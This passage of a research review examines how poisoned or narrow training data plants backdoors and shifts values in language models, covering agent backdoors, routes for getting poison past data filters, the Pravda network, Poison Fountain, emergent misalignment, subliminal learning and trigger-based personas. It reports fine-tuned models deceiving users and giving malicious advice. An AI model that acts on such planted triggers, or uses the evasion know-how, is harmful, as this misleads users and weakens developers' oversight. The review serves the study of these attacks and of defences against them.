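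Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with much less poison. The smallest amount was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The finished agent produced the harmful command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. This is only a rough estimate, because it comes from a single training run and 20 times as much poison gave a rate of 0.8 per cent. Still, a similar amount of poison reliably made a pretrained model produce gibberish but had very little effect here. The later training, which the gibberish models did not go through, may explain part of the difference.

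The agent experiment does not show whether the number of poisoned documents required stays constant as datasets grow, because all three models trained on the same amount of text. It also does not extend the earlier result to larger models, because Souly and colleagues had already tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their largest dataset was small by current standards. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times as large.

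Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they didn't have the pretraining budget to confirm this.

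### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives fine-tuning and preference tuning, and they say that they did not assess realistic later training. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that such backdoors survive both. In their one test of this sort, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the Pythia models that switched to German on German questions with English answers, which brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

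A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had tested whether four attacks would survive later training. The attacks made the model produce gibberish, reveal the instructions in its prompt, comply with harmful requests or give biased comparisons between products or facts. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, three of the four still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning and preference tuning. The exception was compliance with harmful requests, which, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), did not persist as strongly. The gibberish attack survived even at 0.001 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so they could not test how survival changes when larger models are trained on more data.

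Later training seems to work best against a backdoor when its examples cover the same kind of behaviour as the backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor for harmful requests that was planted with only about 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples. Preference tuning on clean examples about harmlessness then deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, but their backdoor concerned computer commands, and preference tuning had little effect on it. The success rate of the strongest version fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent.

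This pattern is partly reassuring about values. Developers work hard to train models to refuse harmful requests, so poisoning meant to stop a model from refusing has to overcome that training. A planted habit is more likely to survive in an area the developers didn't think to cover.

The brand preferences do not fully fit this pattern. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general chat and safety examples, and the preference for the favoured company faded anyway. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the largest about 14 per cent. In Hu and colleagues' agents, by contrast, the larger models had stronger backdoors after the same clean training. The two teams planted very different behaviours in fairly small models, so it is still unclear whether poison is easier or harder to remove from larger models.

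### Getting poison past data selection

In all these training experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the data themselves. A real attacker would have to publish them and hope that a developer's selection process let them through. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the data was always the attacker's main difficulty, more than producing enough of them, because an attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned page was included could make that page longer.

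Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of getting through for text posted in the comments of ordinary web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

About 3.4 per cent of the pages in a recent Common Crawl sample had comments. The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the comments Graf and colleagues inserted, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting pages passed Olmo 3's filters for quality, language and form. At these rates, an attacker choosing pages at random would succeed on about 0.13 per cent of them, and would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Most of those pages would have no comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this within reach of automated commenting software.

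The estimate could be too high or too low. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't show. The inserted comments averaged only 37.5 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 poisoned comments would contain far less poisoned text than 250 of those documents. But an attacker could concentrate on sites with weak moderation, or on a language with little text online, where the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the data. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser than Olmo 3's. Graf and colleagues only simulated the insertions, to avoid harming real websites.

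Gibberish is also among the easiest kinds of poison to remove. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, random text like that used in the 250-document attack survived in only 1.2 per cent of documents. The trigger for a harmful-request backdoor survived in 6.7 per cent. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent, because they were already fluent and the rewriting model kept their meaning. Rewriting therefore works well against the gibberish attack but much less well against attempts to shift opinions.

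Fluent poison is also hard to filter by other means. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents described the trigger and the command in ordinary prose, so a filter could not rely on an unusual format. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour worked far less well. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour during pretraining with data that did not contain it, which would defeat a filter that searched for the behaviour.

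Defences have performed poorly in tests on fine-tuning data, even though there are far fewer documents to check. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, in most configurations, a language model judging quality and three programs for spotting unusual text found none of the poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences against their hidden-preference attack, including a judge given exact details of the attack, and none stopped it consistently.

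Developers can also look at where text comes from. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to spot sudden additions. These measures don't require developers to recognise the poison, though removing comments would also discard much harmless writing. Hu and colleagues put more trust in checking an agent's commands before the computer runs them, which would catch a dangerous command whatever triggered it. That check would miss a planted preference for one company's products, because the preference shows up only in the model's recommendations.

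## Attempts to plant material on the open web

Graf and colleagues only simulated their planted comments, but other people have put text on the live web hoping to influence AI models. The best-documented efforts are a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network and a protest campaign called Poison Fountain, which feeds faulty text and code to the crawlers that collect training data. Researchers have found material from both in Common Crawl, but nobody has shown that either has changed a model's weights.

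### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports more than 190 websites in the network, while Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports 150. The sites published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, or roughly 10,000 a day. They publish almost no original material and mostly copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

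Few people seem to read these sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the intended readers were probably machines and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

### Two audits with very different results

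In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the audit that made the network famous, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). The audit tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread since April 2022, and reported that they repeated the false claims 33 per cent of the time. According to Gizmodo, the chatbots repeated the story in 33.55 per cent of answers, debunked it in 48.22 per cent and gave no real answer in 18.22 per cent. These percentages fit 450 answers, which would be three per story from each chatbot.

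A smaller audit a few weeks later found far less repetition. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern. They asked each chatbot every question four times in each city, because a chatbot's answers vary, and classified all 416 answers by hand.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
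| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false stories spread by the network | 5 questions from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure details in Pravda articles |
| Answers | 450, judging by the percentages | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33.55% | 5% (21 answers) |
| Citations of Pravda sites | by 7 of the 10 chatbots | in 8% of answers (34) |

Only four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site used it to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third presented the Pravda article as one side of "conflicting reports".

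Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard chose obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. Obscurity mattered in their own audit, where Pravda links appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of the 160 answers to the other obscure questions, but in none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims. NewsGuard's question "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" produced no links, according to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

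The choice of questions cannot explain the whole gap, though. Even if all 21 false answers came from the ten obscure questions, the rate for those questions would be only 6.6 per cent.

The choice of chatbots probably explains some of the remainder. NewsGuard tested six chatbots that the later audit did not, and results differed a lot between products. Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers in the later audit, and Microsoft's Copilot supplied nearly all the Pravda links. Timing may also matter, because by late April news coverage of NewsGuard's report had put corrections online for chatbots to find, and companies had had time to block the sites.

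Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunking, so if it made this error, it did so when sorting individual answers. NewsGuard did not publish its full questions or scoring rules, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

The lower figure is also fragile, because it comes from only 13 questions. Each question accounts for 32 answers, so if every chatbot had failed one more question, the rate would have risen from 5 to nearly 13 per cent. Neither audit estimates how often ordinary users see such claims, since few people ask about stories this obscure.

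### Live search or training

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. In this process, called retrieval, the product adds text from the pages it finds to the model's context, and the model uses that text to write its reply. Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, so when a chatbot cites a Pravda article it has just found, the citation is evidence about the search results rather than the model's training. The company can stop such citations by blocking the site.

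NewsGuard's summary says the Pravda network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots, though it also mentions web crawlers. Some press reports turned this into a claim about training. For example, Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* describes a strategy to infiltrate "training data".

People easily confuse poisoned training data with false pages found through live search. In February 2026, the BBC technology columnist Thomas Germain published a deliberately false article that named him the champion hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Several chatbots repeated the claim, and they seemed to take it more seriously for a while after he edited the article to say that it was not satire. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) presents this as a training problem, but answers that change after an edit to a web page almost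 certainly come from live search.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover. A search on one of these subjects returns whatever has been published, which is sometimes mainly Pravda articles. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

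False answers to obscure questions are only weak evidence for retrieval, because a claim planted in training data would also be most likely to survive in the weights where few other pages contradicted it. Links in the answers are better evidence, but only four of the 21 false answers relied on a Pravda link. The other 17 could have come from different web pages, from the weights or from the model's own invention. The researchers think invention is unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help to separate the remaining causes.

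Data voids do not rule out deliberate manipulation either. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, which doesn't look like careful targeting. But Pravda publishes 10,000 articles a day, so it will fill some voids without targeting them.

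### Looking for propaganda in the weights

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) comes closest to testing the training route. DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. It found 37 articles up to November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so all 40,000 articles would make up 0.002 per cent of one crawl. Developers' filters may also remove some of them.

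To look for text stored in a model's weights, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had been through pretraining but no chat training. DFRLab gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue with the original wording. Without web search, a model can reproduce a long passage this way only if it memorised the passage in training. DFRLab could not test for Pravda articles because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of them.

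The study did find other state propaganda. The model completed a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model also recalled a Chinese state broadcaster's press release about a documentary on the Iraq War.

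This is good evidence that the model learned the texts in training, but it shows little about how the model answers questions. A model that can recite an article from its first line may not repeat the article's claims when a user asks about Ukraine, and DFRLab did not test a chat version of the model for that. A false belief about laboratories would also not, by itself, be a change in values.

The test found no trace of other propaganda. The researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of the nearly 10,000 pages that Common Crawl held from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. Many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms, were blank in Common Crawl because their text appears only after a browser runs a script, and its crawler doesn't run scripts.

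DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the Pravda articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is possible, since Graf and colleagues' small models picked up brand preferences from repeated claims, although fine-tuning removed most of the effect. DFRLab also cites the 250-document experiment, but that experiment planted a trigger that made models produce gibberish and did not change their opinions.

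Developers can reduce the risk without waiting for proof. The team behind the language model TildeOpen removed the Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data. Blocking known domains avoids the need to judge each article, but it misses the same material on other websites, including those Pravda takes it from.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain came to public attention in January 2026 through a report in The Register, a technology news site. According to Futurism, the project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The claim that the project's members work for major US AI companies rests on the word of an anonymous insider who spoke to The Register.

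The Poison Fountain campaign asks website owners to set up their servers to answer AI crawlers' page requests with material from its feed, which generates new text or code for every request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of these responses and checked 322 by hand. They found invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68 per cent of those they checked. One passage reported a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. The checkers found no defect in the remaining third, so much of the material may be harmless.

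Critics doubt the campaign can work. Futurism questioned how many site owners would join and whether AI companies would filter out the faulty material. TechRadar also pointed to filtering and warned that polluting the web can harm people other than the intended target.

The filtering objection is only partly right. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's output through public filters that developers use to prepare training data. The code filter accepted 93.6 per cent of the code, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Three text filters accepted 50.8, 13.0 and 0.1 per cent of the text. They rejected text mostly because it was laid out like technical documentation, and they rejected genuine documentation for the same reason. None of them checked whether the content was true. Companies' private filters may be better, but outsiders cannot test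 them.

Even the high figure for code applies only if the code is in a public code repository, because the filter works on files from those repositories. Poison Fountain sends its code to web crawlers instead, but a separate tool called Slopinator automatically uploads the code to a repository.

Low uptake looks like a bigger obstacle. Common Crawl captured only 14 Poison Fountain documents between January and June 2026, all from the developer's feed. The researchers identified one independent website that served the material, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The developer wrote more than half of the posts on the project's Reddit forum. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more documents, but the companies do not publish what they collect.

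The documents also lack a shared trigger phrase for a model to learn, the feature that made 250 documents enough in the laboratory. Poison Fountain's organisers want general damage, and in Halder and colleagues' experiments such damage depended on the corrupted share of all the training data. Fourteen pages among billions would be far too few. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, and nobody else has published measurements of how it affects one.

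Other protest tools have more modest aims. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes Iocaine, which serves nonsense to crawlers in the hope of making collection unprofitable. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, and found one Nepenthes page. Protest text can therefore get into training data, though a single page is very unlikely to affect a model.

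### What would prove a successful attack

To prove that a planted text changed a model, an investigator would first have to show that the text was in that model's training data. The model would then have to show the predicted behaviour with web search switched off and after its normal fine-tuning. Because the behaviour might still have another cause, the investigator would also need a comparison, ideally with a second model trained on the same data without the planted text.

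Outsiders can seldom confirm that planted text entered a model's training data, because most companies keep that data secret. Anyone can search open datasets such as FineWeb, but a company may use only part of a public dataset or filter it again. Comparing the model with one trained without the planted text is harder still, because retraining a large model is extremely expensive. Researchers could use an earlier version of the same model instead, but developers change many other things between versions.

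Both campaigns work in ways that make their influence on a model harder to prove. Pravda copies its articles from other sites, so a future model that repeats one of its stories may have learned it from RT or any other site that carried it. Poison Fountain generates new text for each request. This helps the text get past programs that remove duplicates, and it also leaves investigators no fixed text to search for in a dataset or a model.

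A researcher could avoid some of these problems by inventing a harmless fact, publishing it on a few pages and asking later models about it with search switched off. If a model reproduced the fact and an earlier version did not, it had very probably learned the fact from those pages during training. A change in values would be much harder to trace because a general tendency, unlike an invented name or date, could have come from almost anywhere in the data.

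## Narrow training data that changes a model's general character

Nobody has traced a model's values back to particular web pages, but researchers can fine-tune a model on a small set of chosen examples and then test it on unrelated subjects. Since 2025, several teams have found that fine-tuning on one narrow subject can change a model's behavior on many others. This is the most direct evidence that training data can change a model's values.

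### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to programming questions and found that it became malicious on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want, for example by deceiving people. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study that reproduced the result, describes the data as 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security weakness. None of the examples expressed hostility to people, yet the fine-tuned model sometimes deceived users, gave malicious advice or praised the Nazis.

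*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) compares two rates from Betley and colleagues' original study. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they chose in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how widely the model's conduct had changed.

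The original study also had two control sets. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code in examples with an educational purpose produced the effect. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the result. The difference seems to lie in what an answer implies about the assistant giving it, since supplying insecure code is helpful when a user wants it for a lesson.

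Wang and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on any set of wrong answers made the model misaligned, more so than fine-tuning on insecure code. The correct answers did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. A model trained on wrong advice about cars told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

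Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, by rewarding wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect that training strengthened something the model had already learned. People who can only rate answers might therefore have a similar influence, though a crowd of users is much less consistent than a grader that rewards errors every time.

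### Differences between models

Many models trained on insecure code do not change in this way. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, so that comparing the two would exclude any effect of fine-tuning on code in general. They repeated this with a second random seed. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

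Only two of the 12 models became clearly worse with both seeds, and three others did with one seed. The two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, but size can't be the whole explanation, because *Re-Emergent Misalignment* lists a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters as one of the two most affected in the original study.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent after training on good advice.

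The same narrow training can affect even a single model differently at different stages of its pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that when copies of a model saved at various points in pretraining received the same insecure-code training, some became more misaligned and others became slightly safer.

### Inferring the speaker from the examples

According to the leading explanation, the model infers what kind of speaker would produce the training examples and then answers as that speaker would. Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, made this argument in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. A chatbot has been trained to write as a helpful assistant, but in the insecure-code data this assistant harms its users. Training could make the assistant malicious only when it writes Python, but such a character would be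 very odd and is rare in pretraining text, while a generally malicious character is much more familiar.

Bayes' rule gives a simple version of the argument:

P(speaker | examples) ∝ P(examples | speaker) × P(speaker)

A generally malicious speaker and one who is malicious only in code would be equally likely to write the examples, so the first factor on the right is the same for both. The second factor is how common each speaker was in earlier training, and it is larger for the generally malicious one. An ordinary helpful assistant would also have written the code in the educational examples, so training on them should not change the model's character. Training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, and Evans says nobody has a full explanation.

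Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into simpler features, and found features that became more active after training on bad examples. They artificially strengthened or weakened each feature, a technique called steering. The most influential feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Some reasoning models trained to give wrong answers wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy persona".

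Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening one such feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to flatter or to invent facts in one field also did so in others, while a malicious character carried over less strongly.

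A rival explanation is that the training wears away the good behaviour that developers have added, without giving the model a new character. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, because models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (r = −0.60). But Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the normal version, so the loss of safety training can't be the only cause.

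Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to overtraining. In their experiments, it appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. Overtraining explains when the change happens better than it explains why continued training on code should make a model threaten people, so this explanation and the speaker explanation can both be true.

### Harmless facts that point to a person

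If a model infers from its training examples what kind of speaker wrote them, the examples can change its character even if they show no bad conduct. Betley and colleagues tested this in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, describe one of its experiments, in which GPT-4.1 learned to answer requests for a bird's name with one of 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were someone from the 19th century. The effect was much weaker in open models.

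Evans told Qureshi about a more worrying case, in which the team trained a model on 90 harmless answers to questions about personal matters such as favourite music. Many people could have given each answer, but together the answers matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to give its name as Hitler and express his political views, although the researchers had carefully kept politics out of the training data. They got similar results with American presidents, including early ones, who are written about much less online.

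When the team mixed 90 examples of this kind with 3,000 ordinary answers, the persona appeared only in response to a trigger. A filter that checks each example separately would probably pass all of them. The attack works only if the model learned enough in pretraining to recognize whose life the 90 answers describe.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, is harder to explain as an inference about the speaker. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and have it continue short sequences of numbers. They discard any reply that isn't made up only of numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune another copy, the student, on the remaining sequences without showing it the instruction.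 The student often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal, and may bring owls into its stories.

The effect depends greatly on how the training adjusts the weights. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that had been told to love cats. When they let training change every weight freely, the student chose the cat 3 per cent of the time. They also used low-rank adaptation, which adds a restricted change to each table of weights:

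ΔW = BA

B and A are much smaller tables, and their shared dimension, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. With a rank of 1, the student chose the cat 87 per cent of the time. Feng and colleagues think that this limit favours simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats may be a simpler way to match the teacher's numbers than learning the sequences themselves.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must start from the same base model. Evans compares the number patterns to a fingerprint. A small change in a model's preferences slightly alters the numbers it writes, and training a closely related model on those numbers partly recreates the change. Feng and colleagues found that a trait could pass between different base models, but only weakly. The hidden preferences in Draganov and colleagues' filtered answers also passed between models.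 Researchers later attributed this to faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and language models can often spot.

Researchers still disagree about how a love of owls passes from a teacher model to its student. One proposal is that raising the probability of the word "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. Another is that the preference passes through rare places in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would choose different continuations. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way as this trivial trait.

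An outsider could, in principle, instruct a public chatbot to adopt some attitude and post its replies online, hoping that the company would train a related model on them. None of these experiments tested this, and the replies would be a tiny part of the training data. The risk is greater inside a company that trains a small model mainly on the output of a larger related model, because an unwanted trait could pass to the small model even after staff had removed every visible example of it.

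### Clean data that strengthens the effect

Draganov and colleagues' results suggested that clean examples of the same kind can move a model back towards normal behaviour. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can instead strengthen the effect of poisoned ones that share a trigger. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 600 requests for bird names, each containing the name Michael and paired with an old-fashioned answer. Afterwards, 8.1 per cent of the model's answers to other questions from "Michael" showed a 19th-century character. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, paired with modern bird names, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9 per cent but stayed low for everyone else.

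The same happened with number sequences. A teacher model that had been told to speak German wrote 5,000 sequences for users called Michael. A student model trained only on these never answered in German, but with 100,000 ordinary sequences for other users added to the training data, the student answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time. Training on only the original 5,000 for the same number of steps as the larger set did not have this effect.

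Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the student can link the trait to either. It tends to choose the task, which has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task contradict that link and leave the trigger as the better explanation. The share of the trait that the student shows when the trigger is present is:

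L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. Because the constants are illustrative, the closeness of these figures to the measured results does not test the theory. The formula also does not explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without any clean data.

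### Pretraining text about AI

Fine-tuning experiments use thousands of examples, while most public writing about AI reaches a model in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects how a model behaves when it answers as an AI assistant. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. For one version, they removed most discussion of AI and negative stories about other intelligent beings. For two others, they added machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the data, in which AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

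In each test question, the model had to choose between a good action and a bad one in a situation where an AI system could deceive people, avoid being shut down or gain power. The added documents covered situations like those in only one of the two groups of questions.

| Pretraining text about AI | Bad choices, situations covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
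| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which extended to situations they did not cover. The documents about bad behaviour raised the rate only slightly, and only on questions that resembled them. The improvement from filtering is hard to interpret, because the filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as stories about dangerous machines.

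Fine-tuning and preference tuning reduced the differences but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. The model whose pretraining included added text about bad behaviour also did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so including such text early does not necessarily make the finished model worse.

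These results show that pretraining text can affect a general tendency, but the added text came to about 5.5 billion tokens, so they give little reason to think that a few stories could do the same. Tice and colleagues were able to do only one full training run for each version, and they tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is a poor substitute for observing what a model does.

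### Values in preference data

Ordinary preference data can also change more than a developer intends. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) took four public collections of paired replies and used a small language model to list the values each reply expressed. For each of 15 values, such as honesty, empathy or humour, they kept the pairs in which only one reply expressed that value and marked that reply as preferred. They then preference-tuned eight open models, training a separate copy of each model for each value.

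Training on one value also changed how often the models expressed others, sometimes including opposing ones. Training on positive values made the models safer when users asked for something dangerous. But training on any of the values made the models more humanlike in their writing, more validating, and more sycophantic, so a developer who rewards empathy or curiosity may also get more flattery.

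The labels were imperfect. Human checkers confirmed the intended value in about 77 per cent of sampled replies overall, but in only 38 per cent of those labelled as empathetic. The same labelling method also measured which values the trained models expressed, so a bias in it could affect both the training and the measured results.

Political opinions in the data can become more lopsided in the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They varied the share of training examples that matched each group and measured the model's leaning as:

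Agreement with group 1 = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model's answer matched each group's majority. A score of 0.5 means the model favours neither group. On questions the training covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If 70 per cent of the examples matched Democrats, for example, the score would be above 0.7. The models also leaned the same way on questions the training didn't cover, though less strongly. Letting them reason before answering reduced the exaggeration but did not stop them from learning the preference.

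Smaller models then picked up these leanings by training on the first model's answers to other tasks, even though that data contained no explicit opinion questions. A group that supplies most of the opinions in a training set could therefore influence models that never train on those opinions directly.

### Repair and screening

A small amount of good data can appear to repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead left 0.5 per cent misaligned. The model given health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one given secure code, so some effect of the original training remained.

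Stopping the training earlier also helps. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became misaligned, training could have stopped before the misalignment appeared and the model would have kept at least 90 per cent of what it had learned about the task.

Evans is more cautious about repairs, because misalignment can persist in situations that resemble the original training. His team trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a few seafood recipes that contained harmful ingredients. The model suggested freelance work when a user asked how to make money quickly, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when the user asked about making money in the maritime industry. A standard safety test would probably miss this behavior because it would be unlikely to mention the sea.

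Whether a repair works also depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues removed a model's political leaning by fine-tuning it again on a balanced set of opinions. Preference tuning on the same set left the model close to its earlier leaning, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become neutral.

Developers could try to avoid the need for repair by screening training data with persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that represents a trait such as malice or sycophancy. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activity on examples with and without the trait. They can then measure how strongly a new document moves the activity in that direction, to try to predict how training on the document would change the model.

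Vetter and colleagues tested a closely related method using features they had found with sparse autoencoders. For each feature, they scored a million web pages by the feature's average activity and fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-scoring pages. This strengthened 21 of the 23 features, as expected. The pages included stories about villains, accounts of abuse and sarcastic opinion pieces, but training on them did not reliably make the models misaligned. Such a screen would therefore raise many false alarms. It might also miss the 90 facts about Hitler, since none of them suggests a malicious speaker when read alone.

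Monitoring the model during training may be more useful. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, before the ordinary tests found any misalignment.

### How concentrated the data has to be

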